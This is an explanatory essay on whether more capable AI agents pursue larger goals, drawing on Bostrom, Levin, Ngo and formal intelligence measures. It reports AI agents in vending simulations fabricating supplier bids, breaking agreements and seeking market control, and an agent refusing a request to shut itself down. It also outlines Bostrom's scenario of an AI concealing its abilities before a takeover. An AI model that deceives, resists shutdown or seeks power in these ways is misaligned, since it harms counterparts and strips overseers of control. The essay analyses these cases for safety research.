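# Whether greater capability implies the ability to pursue larger goals

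## The claim and its three readings

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that a more capable agent can pursue larger goals. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The assumption matters most in debates about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. On this view, such a system could pursue its values on a scale that no person or institution could match, and a mistake in those values would do great harm. Critics reply that this argument moves without justification from what an agent can do to what it wants, or from intelligence to power.

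*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016), a short article on how to give machines goals compatible with human ones, contains an early version of the assumption. It argues that as an agent's capabilities grow, "the consequences for slight deviations from human values will become greatly magnified", because a more capable agent is better able to achieve its goals, however arbitrary they are. Its example of a slight deviation is a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, fails to grasp that the family loves it, and cooks it. The robot has no malice and no large goal. A far more capable machine with an equally small flaw could do far more damage, and the argument doesn't require its goals to be larger than the robot's. Whether they would be larger, or whether the machine would use larger means to reach the same goal, are separate questions.

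### One shop, three levels of capability

Suppose that an owner hands a small shop to an agent with a single instruction: keep it in stock.

At the lowest level the agent is clumsy, and something close to it has existed. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment that the AI company Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems for safety. For about a month in 2025 the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model could search the web, message customers, keep notes and change prices, while Andon Labs staff did the carrying. It reordered when stock ran low and found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that somebody had asked for. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to people who pressed for them, and passed up an offer of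 $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. The shop lost money. An agent like this could keep one refrigerator reasonably full as long as somebody else covered the losses. In the imagined case it wants full shelves, and its means are searches, messages and a little cash. (Anthropic's actual instruction was to make a profit by stocking popular products, which asks for more than full shelves.)

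If the agent now had the skill of a good human manager, it could run a chain of shops. Its goal would be the same, since the instruction still concerns this one shop. It is harder to predict how the agent would pursue that goal. It might sign up a second supplier in case the first fails, rent a warehouse, or just do the same job with fewer mistakes.

The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), says the real shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared after Anthropic and Andon Labs moved to the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 and supplied better tools. The business also spread to New York and London, but this isn't evidence that the AI shopkeeper had adopted larger goals. People at Anthropic decided to expand because colleagues outside San Francisco felt left out. A second AI agent, which the experimenters had installed as chief executive to put pressure on the shopkeeper,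 ended a message about revenue targets with "Build the empire." That is thin evidence of ambition, because the agent had been assigned the role of a demanding boss.

At the highest level, the agent is a superintelligence that could perhaps reorganize a continent's food supply, given time and access. Its goal is still to keep one shop in stock. It might place its orders, as the good manager did, and otherwise do nothing. Or it might work out that the shelves could go empty if a harvest failed, the wholesaler went bankrupt, or the owner switched the agent off, and act to prevent each of these. We cannot predict which it will do from the instruction alone.

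### Capability, goals and power

Capability is how well an agent can bring about the outcomes that it or others choose, across many tasks and situations. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses the narrower notion of intelligence, meaning "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent could be very intelligent in this sense and still lack capability, for example because it has no hands and no bank account. Some philosophers would also include good judgment about ends in the definition of intelligence.

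A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. For the imagined shopkeeper, full shelves are the final goal and a delivery van is an instrumental one. In Anthropic's office, profit was the final goal and stock was instrumental. Here, a program "wants" an outcome if its choices steer towards it, whether or not it has feelings. Bostrom similarly objects to the term "AI drives", which the researcher Stephen Omohundro used for common instrumental goals. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

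Goals also differ in scale, meaning how much of the world they concern, over how long, and with what resources. A goal can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

Power is control over resources, people and events. It may come from intelligence, but it may also come from law, inheritance or somebody else's permission. In 2025, after a report of shoplifting, the office shopkeeper began negotiating to make a staff member its security officer at $10 an hour, until another employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's minimum. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026 an agent named Luna had hired two full-time workers for a San Francisco store. Luna may well have been the better manager, but its power to hire came from Andon Labs, which formally employs the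 two workers and guarantees their pay. The firm's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, guesses that AI could take over a vending business today, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. Lichtenberg attributes the differences between these dates to regulation and physical unpredictability rather than to intelligence. The dates are one entrepreneur's guesses about his own field, but the distinction between power and intelligence holds even if they are wrong.

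### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Much of the later discussion starts from two theses in Bostrom's paper. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. One such agent is a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

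Bostrom attaches conditions to the orthogonality thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns intelligence, not rationality in some richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future suffering except what will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that this may be irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom makes the qualification that matters most here in a footnote, where he says that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Sarma and Hay add that this is "not a free orthogonality", because a goal partly determines the skills an agent needs. For example, a system for sorting family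 photographs needs computer vision but not computer algebra.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, great intelligence need not come with great ambitions. The thesis does not settle whether the methods people actually use to build capable systems tend to produce ambitious ones.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, protecting one's final goals from change, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The imagined shopkeeper, for instance, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't reorder milk afterward. Intelligence matters because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons.

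The formal statement covers "many" agents rather than all, and Bostrom gives several reasons for this. Gathering resources takes effort, and an agent without efficient technology for acquiring or using them may do better to leave them alone. An agent that arrives late may find that competitors already hold everything within reach. Bostrom concedes that when an agent is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways nobody fully understands. More thinking power isn't always worth having either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion, that a very wide range of final goals would lead to unlimited acquisition of resources, applies to a superintelligence with no significant rivals. Even where the reasons do apply,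 they make an agent's general aims predictable but not its particular actions.

### The ability, motive and means readings

"A more capable agent can pursue larger goals" can therefore mean three things. On the ability reading, a more capable agent can achieve larger outcomes, whatever it wants. Sarma and Hay's sentence about magnified deviations is an example. On the motive reading, more capable agents come to want larger outcomes. The orthogonality thesis bears directly on this reading. On the means reading, more capable agents use larger means even when their final goals are small. Instrumental convergence is relevant here.

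A brilliant physicist might want only a good garden. She could perhaps design a reactor, but she spends her evenings growing roses. If every gifted person were like her, the ability reading would be true and the other two false.

Conversely, a child can have a goal as large as ending all war and be able to do almost nothing to achieve it. The size of an agent's goals is therefore a poor guide to its capability.

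The case for the means reading comes from Bostrom, who imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens inside one small volume of space. He argues that it would still have reason to harvest resources from outside that volume, both to build stronger defenses around it and to calculate better uses for what it contains. The argument has the same structure if the volume is a glass case holding a single vase, where the final goal would concern only the vase but the precautions could fill a solar system.

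Such cases show only that the three don't always occur together. Ambition might still tend to rise with capability, as weight does with height. An agent also can't use large means that it is unable to control, so accepting the means reading for a superintelligence involves accepting much of the ability reading.

### What would count as evidence

The natural test of the ability reading is to hold the goal fixed and vary the capability. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test of this sort, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with adversarial suppliers and late deliveries. The score is its final money balance, averaged over five runs. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. These results show that one model did a fixed job better than another. They are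 weaker evidence about larger jobs, because every model runs the same small business, and a test of the ability reading also has to vary the size of the task.

The motive reading needs evidence about what systems pursue when no instruction settles the matter, or about whether they enlarge the goals that people give them. Anecdotes are hard to interpret. In 2026, journalists at *Fortune* tried out Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose task was to buy supplies for a conference, and one of them asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Lichtenberg reports that it refused. Staying in operation may have been a final goal, or an instrumental one, since an agent that has terminated itself can't deliver the supplies. The refusal may also have had nothing to do with survival. Vendo had already rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead, and it may have turned down anything that resembled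 a trick. Repeating the request after the delivery, when the task no longer gave Vendo a reason to continue, would help separate these explanations.

The means reading concerns how an agent goes about its task, which a score for success can hide. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) separates the two, covering how well an agent performs under "capabilities" and behavior such as power-seeking and deception under "misbehavior". Both kinds of misbehavior have appeared in the firm's simulated businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, had mostly dropped such tactics apart from some price-fixing, and it also performed worse, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus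 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 then reached a record average of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids and breaking agreements with rival agents. In the same competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also broke an agreement, proposing a minimum price and soon selling below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

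All of this took place in simulation, with profit as the goal. Profit has no natural limit, so an agent that corners a market to increase it may be using large means for a large goal. The shop whose owner asks only for full shelves would be a clearer test, because an agent that tried to control the wholesaler there would be going far beyond what keeping the shelves full required.

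## What makes one goal larger than another

People call a goal large for at least four reasons: it extends far in space or time, it takes many steps, it can use a lot of resources, or it affects many people. A small shop can aim both to keep its shelves full and to make a profit, but only the profit goal has no natural limit.

Researchers cannot yet measure any of these directly in an AI system. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" that are precise enough for measurement, but offers only the start of such a definition. The four measures are therefore informal, and they apply to goals already put into words.

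### Four measures of scale

A goal's reach is the region of space and the period of time in which events count towards its success. The goal of keeping a room warm tonight covers only that room and lasts until morning. Reach depends on what the goal is about, which may differ from where the agent gets the means to achieve it. Someone may heat the room with gas from another continent without having any goal that concerns that continent.

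The number of steps in a goal is the length of the shortest plan that would achieve it from where the agent starts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses plan length as a stand-in for what it calls goal complexity. Turning off a light is simple, while finding a life partner or setting the right interest rate for a national economy is complex. The paper compares a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps to the exit, more choices at each junction, and more things that have to happen at once. Counting steps misses some of this, since a thousand identical steps make a long but easy plan. The count also depends on the agent's tools, so a shopkeeper with an online account can order milk in one step.

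The third measure is the amount of resources that can go toward a goal before satisfaction stops rising. A goal is satiable if the greatest satisfaction an agent could get from it stops rising at some finite amount of resources. It is open-ended if, for any amount, a larger amount would raise that maximum further. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the desire for oxygen as an example of a satiable goal. A diver with faulty equipment will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone with enough air keeps a growing stockpile of canisters. The desire to improve the world is open-ended.

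A satiable goal can still require a lot of resources, because satisfaction might not stop rising until the agent has an entire galaxy. A goal can also be insatiable even though satisfaction has an upper limit. Suppose that S(r) = r/(1 + r). One unit of resources gives a satisfaction of 0.5, nine units give 0.9 and 99 units give 0.99. Every further unit still increases satisfaction, which never reaches 1, but the agent has almost nothing left to gain. Goals that involve becoming ever more certain of something can have a satisfaction function like this.

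If Anyone Builds It also argues that an agent with many satiable preferences and a single open-ended one is open-ended as a whole. The algebra is right, since a sum keeps rising if one part levels off and the other keeps rising. The supplement also concludes that such an agent would prefer to use all the universe's remaining resources on the open-ended preference. That follows only if doing so doesn't take away anything else the agent values. For example, a person who wants to improve the world and also wants free evenings will stop working at some point each day.

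*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, similarly distinguishes preferences that take few resources to satisfy from ambitious ones that take many. It compares the first kind to hunger. For example, developers would need almost no resources to satisfy an AI that wanted only a high score from a grader. The post lists wishes about things far away or in the future among the second kind, because developers have little control over them. Goals that extend further in space or time thus tend to need more resources.

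The last measure is the number of people whose lives would go differently if the agent achieved its goal. *Math for AI safety* points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. The two flights could follow the same route with the same steps and the same battery charge, and only the number of people affected would distinguish them.

### Levin's cognitive light cone

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has proposed comparing all agents, including animals, machines and possible aliens, by the size of their goals. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) argues that a collection of parts forms a single individual when the parts work together towards the same goal state. He uses "goal" in the engineering sense of a state that a feedback system acts to bring about, such as the temperature set on a thermostat.

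Levin places each agent at the center of a diagram, with time on the vertical axis and all three dimensions of space on the horizontal one. He draws a boundary around the events that the agent can "measure, model, and try to affect". The part below the center represents memory, and the part above it represents anticipation. He calls the boundary a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show what a flash of light could reach from a given point. A tick has a tiny cone because it remembers little and senses only what is next to it. A dog remembers a good deal and plans a little, but Levin doubts that anyone could get it to care about events two weeks from now and several miles away. Human memory covers about a century, and some human plans concern the whole planet. Levin sets no upper limit, and he expects that engineered minds will eventually have larger cones than ours.

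The boundary can also move during an agent's life, and Levin's main example is cancer. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells cooperate to build a new one and stop once it is complete, although no single cell contains a plan of a leg. Levin attributes much of this coordination to electrical signals between cells. He argues that a cell that loses contact with its neighbors goes from maintaining an organ over decades to multiplying on its own, even if this kills the body within a year. When experimenters altered the voltage of one group of cells in tadpoles with normal genes, pigment cells began to behave like a spreading cancer. The opposite change prevented tumors that human cancer genes normally cause. These results are good evidence that electrical signals influence tumors, but the claim that the cells' goals shrank is Levin's interpretation.

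*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a later statement of Levin's theory, describes how the cone expands. When cells join a network, their goals grow because they become more capable. They can sense and act at a greater distance, and their combined computing capacity gives them more memory and better prediction.

Pezzulo and Levin (2026) apply the idea to machines in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*. They define the cone as the size of the goals that a system can "represent and pursue". A bacterium tracks the sugar in its immediate surroundings. A person can buy sugar for a cake, and can also work to stabilize world food prices over the coming century, beyond their own lifetime. Besides space and time, the cone has other dimensions, including the complexity of goals and the range of beings an agent cares about. An agent may score high on one dimension and low on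 another. A honey bee, for example, navigates long distances but has little grasp of the distant future.

They think existing AI systems can be very flexible within tasks that people define, but that much of what defines those tasks, including the training data, available actions and rewards, comes from outside the system, though they say this is changing quickly. They give no figure for the cone of any AI system and say the formal tools for measuring such things still need work.

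### Why this makes the claim nearly true by definition

Levin writes that the size and shape of the boundary "defines the sophistication of the agent" and also determines the scale of its goals. If so, capability and goal size are the same quantity, and it is true by definition that a more capable agent can pursue larger goals.

Writers on AI agents have also combined the two. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to such agents, defines goal complexity as an agent's ability to break down a high-level objective and adapt its plans over long periods. This ability depends on the underlying model, the agent's memory and how much text it can process at once. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* says that more capable agents "can form or pursue more complex goals". Pursuing a complex goal is an achievement, so it belongs to the ability reading,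 but forming one is closer to the motive reading, and evidence for either reading would not settle whether the other is true.

The definition of the cone has also varied. In 2019 it covered what an agent tries to affect. In the recorded talk *TAME video my recording trimmed*, Levin stresses that it represents the states an agent is trying to manage, not how far it can sense, so a person working towards world peace has an enormous cone. Chis-Ciure and Levin's *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* instead defines it by the scale of the goal state that a system can "reliably achieve". By that definition, world peace lies outside everybody's cone, since nobody can reliably achieve it.

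The 2019 wording contains a more modest claim that seems right, which is that capability limits how far an agent's goals can reach. Measuring and modeling are capabilities, while trying to affect something involves a goal. An agent can't deliberately steer towards a state it can't represent, so a tick, for example, can't want world peace. But the cone shows the largest goals available to an agent, and the agent may pursue much smaller ones. On this view, a physicist who spends her evenings growing roses has the same cone as a colleague who spends hers on nuclear disarmament.

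Testing whether capability and goal size rise together requires measuring them separately. Chis-Ciure and Levin offer a possible measure of capability. They divide the effort needed to reach a goal by random search by the effort the organism needs, and take the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. An organism that needs one two-hundredth of the effort of random search scores about 2.3. They apply this to amoebas moving along chemical gradients and to flatworms regrowing their heads in a toxic barium solution, and their estimates range from 200 to 10²¹ times better than random search. The highest estimate, a score of 21, is for a flatworm regrowing a single head, so high efficiency evidently doesn't require a goal with a long reach. Many more cases would be needed to establish whether efficiency tends to rise with reach.

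Some philosophers object to the bottom end of Levin's scale. Chis-Ciure and Levin report Fred Adams's argument that this research uses words such as "memory" and "decision-making" too loosely, and that real cognition requires representations that can be mistaken. If he is right, bacteria and ticks may have no goals to measure. We could still compare people's goals, but whether AI systems meet his standard would be a separate question.

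### Ngo's six traits

The AI researcher Richard Ngo treats the size of an agent's goals as only partly determined by its intelligence. *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), his essay on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), divides goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree. Self-awareness is understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behavior affects it. Planning means considering many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. Consequentialism, in Ngo's sense, means choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes. Scale means that the choice is sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods. Coherence means that the agent works as a unit towards the plan it judges best. Flexibility means that it changes its plan when circumstances change.

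An agent can have some of these traits without the others. Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it steers drivers around traffic. A language model might one day answer questions that no human can and still lack all six. He compares such a system to the human visual system, which does a lot of useful processing without being very goal-directed itself.

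An agent low in scale cares only about small events and may ignore the long-term effects of its actions, though the definition allows it to predict those effects accurately. Ngo takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent AGIs would be less focused on large-scale goals than humans are, so whether greater capability implies larger goals is an open question. Scale and capability aren't completely separate, however, because Ngo describes the traits as abilities and expects AI systems to acquire them more easily if they are very intelligent. He also argues that goals learned in small settings tend to generalize to larger ones, but that is a claim about how ambitions arise rather than what scale means.

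Ngo also distinguishes what an agent wants from the objective for which designers or evolution selected it. The two may differ, which affects all four measures. Insects sustain complicated societies by instinct, without understanding what a society is, so anyone who inferred an ant's goals from the size of its colony would greatly overestimate them.

### Four goals compared

The table applies the four measures to an endless calculation, a household object, a microbe and a voter. The voter's final goal is a stable climate, and the vote is a means to it.

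| Goal | Reach in space and time | Steps | Resources it can absorb | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever more digits of pi | No particular place, no end date | Endless but repetitive | Unlimited | None |
| One car red for ever | A few cubic meters, for ever | A few, then occasional repainting | Little for paint, unlimited for certainty | The owner and a few others |
| A bacterium following sugar | Microns and minutes | Two kinds of move, repeated | What one cell can use | None |
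| A stable climate, for a citizen who votes on climate policy | The planet, for centuries | A handful for the citizen, a vast number for everybody together | Very large but limited | Billions |

The bacterium's goal is small by almost any standard. It swims straight or turns in a random new direction, and turns more often when conditions get worse. The citizen's goal is clearly larger. But the table doesn't show whether a stable climate is a larger goal than calculating ever more digits of pi. The calculation can absorb more resources and never ends, while the climate matters to billions of people. To rank the two goals, somebody would first have to decide which of these differences counts.

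The calculation also shows that capability doesn't limit every kind of scale. A few lines of code can compute pi for as long as the hardware lasts. Such a fixed program makes no real choices, so it may not count as an agent. If it could move its work to whichever processor was free, it would more plausibly be an agent, though still not a clever one. Very simple agents can therefore have open-ended goals, even though they can't have goals about world peace.

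The citizen has a very large goal but ordinary abilities and almost no power. Ngo observes that some people hope to influence the whole world for centuries or longer, although evolution never selected their ancestors to care about anything so remote. The citizen's one vote does very little to achieve such a goal. The future climate lies inside the citizen's cone on Levin's 2019 definition, but outside it on the stricter definition, which includes only what an agent can reliably achieve.

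On the ability reading, a goal's size depends mostly on how far its outcomes reach and how many people they affect. Researchers more often measure the length of tasks, as with time horizons, because a test can record it. A system that completes longer programming tasks has shown that it can carry out longer plans, but the finished program may matter to nobody, while an act as brief as signing an order can start a war. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates an agent's impact on its environment separately from the complexity of its goals. An AI that executes trades worth millions of dollars has a more direct impact than one that only recommends trades, even though their plans could be equally complicated.

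On the motive reading, a goal's size depends on how far-reaching the effects are that an agent's choices respond to, which is Ngo's trait of scale. An experimenter could test this by offering an agent two plans with identical results this year and very different results in fifty years, and telling it what the later results would be. Without that information, an agent that can't predict the distant future would look the same as one that doesn't care about it. It would also matter whether the agent's wants can ever be satisfied, since a goal can be open-ended without reaching far.

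On the means reading, a goal's size depends mainly on how many resources the agent could use to pursue it. A typical large goal is one like the red car, which concerns one object and hardly anybody's life but may leave the agent with a use for every additional resource. A goal that can be fully satisfied with few resources gives an agent much less reason to acquire more, but only while that way of satisfying it stays available. Redwood Research compares this to hunger, which takes few resources to satisfy, yet almost anyone who could eat only by lying, cheating or stealing would probably do those things.

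## Arguments that capability enlarges what an agent can achieve

According to the ability reading, a more capable agent can achieve larger outcomes, whatever it wants. This claim needs an argument even if capability is defined as skill at bringing outcomes about, because an agent can become better at reaching its goals without ever reaching a large one. For example, a chess player who improves for thirty years wins more often, but each win is no larger an outcome than before. Two attempts to define intelligence mathematically run into this difficulty.

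### Two measures that leave out size

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, drew on definitions by psychologists to arrive at their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned this sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E

The symbol π stands for the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The coins and the payout are the environment. Because the payout also defines the goal, the same agent has different goals in different environments.

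V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ over the whole future. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most. E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

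Legg and Hutter capped total reward at 1 so that an endless series of rewards would have a finite sum. As a side effect, curing a disease can earn no more than winning a board game. The weights add to the problem because they shrink as a task's shortest description gets longer. Suppose the shortest description of a coin game takes 10 bits and that of a world economy takes 1,000. The coin game then has a weight of about one in a thousand, and the economy about one in 10³⁰¹. If two agents did equally well everywhere else, one that ran the economy perfectly would score lower than one that was a trillionth better at the coin game.

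Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Different weights could give the economy a larger share of the total, but the limit of 1 would still hide how much more is at stake in an economy than in a coin game.

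Legg and Hutter's formula covers one kind of scale, the number of steps in a task. They don't fix how far ahead an agent must look, because any limit would rule out some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. An agent with the highest possible score could therefore carry out very long plans. A higher score alone doesn't show that an agent can do this, because the extra points may come from short tasks.

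Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took a different approach in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He counts all the outcomes that could have happened, and then the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If only one outcome in 1,024 is as good as the actual one, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. The figure reflects how unlikely the agent would be to do this well by chance alone.

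A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ different orders, so putting it into one exact order takes about 226 bits of optimisation. A patient child can do it, and it changes nothing beyond the table. A president's decision whether to start a war is worth one bit if war and peace were equally likely beforehand. The number depends on this assumption. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, makes it explicit as a default, such as what we expect to happen if the agent doesn't act. If the default chance of war were one in a thousand, starting the war would take about 10 bits, still far fewer than sorting the cards. Yudkowsky's own post includes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit.

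Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* raised further cases. By its measure, an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads exerts about one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporizes the coin and builds a vast structure around the sun to power a search for evidence that the coin is gone. A village idiot who happens to know the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein. Another reader asked how the measure differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things.

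Yudkowsky replied that he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits in any single domain, so the idiot with the password wouldn't count as highly intelligent. A definition that counted all success in achieving goals would arguably make Stalin a genius. Yudkowsky's definition is a better account of intelligence, but it widens the gap between intelligence and large outcomes because it deliberately excludes the advantages of having a lot of money.

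### The further premises

The ability reading therefore can't be justified by a definition of intelligence alone. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the central argument in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists ability as a premise separate from the orthogonality thesis. The premise is that an early superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on Earth under its control. A definition of intelligence can establish at most that it would have the cognitive means.

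Greater skill produces much larger outcomes only if four conditions hold. The skill must work outside the tests that measure it. The agent must also be able to acquire and reinvest resources, multiply its output by running faster or in many copies, and overcome anyone who opposes it. The modest claim that a better manager can run a larger shop requires little more than the first condition, but the claim that matters for superintelligence requires all four.

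Skill at one test may not carry over to other tasks. Legg and Hutter compare the chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Bostrom makes a similar point about intelligence tests. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might be good at IQ questions and little else.

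Even a broad skill has limited effect where luck dominates. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that intelligence can't help anyone win at fair roulette, helps slightly at blackjack, and helps a great deal at chess. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger points to one $10 note after another and gives you each note if you say yes. After a dozen rounds, saying yes is clearly the intelligent choice, but in the thirteenth round, saying yes gets you shot. A less intelligent player who didn't notice the pattern might say no and live. Intelligence improves an agent's prospects on average, but the size of the improvement depends on how predictable the world is.

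An agent also needs some way to act on the world, which Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could easily get. He argues that an ordinary screen would be enough, because the system could persuade someone to act on its behalf, though what it could achieve would then depend heavily on who was at the screen.

**Reinvestment.** Small differences in skill can become large differences in outcome if an agent reinvests its gains. Suppose two investors each start with $100,000 and spend nothing. One earns 5% a year and the other earns 50%. After 20 years, the first has about $265,000 (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7 times the starting sum) and the second has about $333 million (1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 times). The second investor's annual return is ten times the first's, but the final sum is more than a thousand times as large.

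This is probably the best reason to expect outcomes to grow faster than skill, but it also requires returns to stay high as the investor gets richer, which they can't do indefinitely. At 50% a year, the second investor would have about $1.1 trillion after 40 years, and more than the world's current annual output shortly after 50. Long before then, the investor would run out of underpriced assets to buy and would move prices with every trade. The calculation shows what an agent could do while it is small compared with its market, but not whether it would want to keep reinvesting or whether anyone would let it.

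**Speed and copies.** An AI system that works ten times as fast as a person and runs in a hundred copies could do a thousand years of human work in a year, if the work can be easily divided among the copies. Copying a trained model takes only more hardware, whereas training another human expert takes decades. An agent that earns money can also buy more computing power, run more copies and earn more. However, many jobs can't be easily divided, and physical and social bottlenecks delay even the fastest worker.

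An agent can become able to pursue larger goals without a new kind of thought, just as many ordinary clerks together can run an empire that no single clerk could. Some skeptics argue that faster machines with more memory would only be doing ordinary thinking with better equipment. That may be a fair objection to some descriptions of superintelligence, but it doesn't show that such machines couldn't achieve more.

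When agents compete, what each can achieve depends on its capability relative to the others'. Two equally matched grandmasters win no more of their games against each other than two equally matched beginners do. Bostrom therefore defines a superintelligence's most important abilities, which he calls "superpowers", relative to everyone else's. He lists six: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an agent has one of these only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the global civilization. At most one agent can therefore have a particular superpower at a time, and if several companies built equally capable systems, none of them would have any.

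In the guide's discussion, some readers worry about an AI that only trades shares. One suggests it might gather trillions of dollars and give its owners dangerous power. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets rather than tolerate such dominance, and jokes that buyers would have to turn up in person and sign for their shares in blood to prove they weren't robots. Property exists only as long as other people recognize it, so an agent that gets rich under a set of rules gives everyone else a reason to change them.

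Bostrom seems to accept that opposition matters. In his takeover scenario, the AI hides its abilities and pretends to be cooperative until it is strong enough to act openly, which would be pointless if nobody could stop it. He also discusses the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1946 it offered to put nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused because it expected other countries to outvote it. The United States might have imposed its will by threatening or waging nuclear war, but only with appalling consequences. Bostrom answers that a much greater lead would greatly reduce such harm. That is plausible, but it means the argument depends on the size of the lead as well as on how capable the leader is.

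### Bostrom's threshold

A set of capabilities exceeds Bostrom's wise-singleton sustainability threshold if a wise singleton with those capabilities, facing no intelligent opposition or competition, could colonize and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe. A singleton is a political order, or a single agent, that is well coordinated internally and has no outside opponents. It is wise, in Bostrom's sense, if it is patient and knows how to avoid catastrophes that would permanently end its prospects.

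To do this, the singleton would initially need only enough ability to acquire the rest later. The final step would probably involve von Neumann probes, spacecraft that travel to another star and build copies of themselves from material they find there. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, refers to an earlier model in which a civilization uses a small fraction of one solar system to send such probes to every reachable galaxy. The model was an existence proof that colonization on this scale is physically possible, so it doesn't show whether anyone could build the probes soon.

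Bostrom thinks the threshold is low. He argues that present-day humanity already exceeds it but lacks unity and wisdom. In his view, a patient and united humanity could postpone dangerous technologies, study its options for as long as necessary and eventually reach the stars. He suggests that people with stone axes and fire may have exceeded the threshold 20,000 years ago, though he admits that this sounds odd because a Stone Age singleton had no chance of forming.

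This supports the ability reading less than it first appears to. If humanity has already crossed the threshold, a superintelligence that crosses it too can't reach much that a united humanity couldn't. It would get there sooner, but speed makes little difference at this scale. Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. An unopposed agent above the threshold would therefore achieve little more in the end by being more intelligent.

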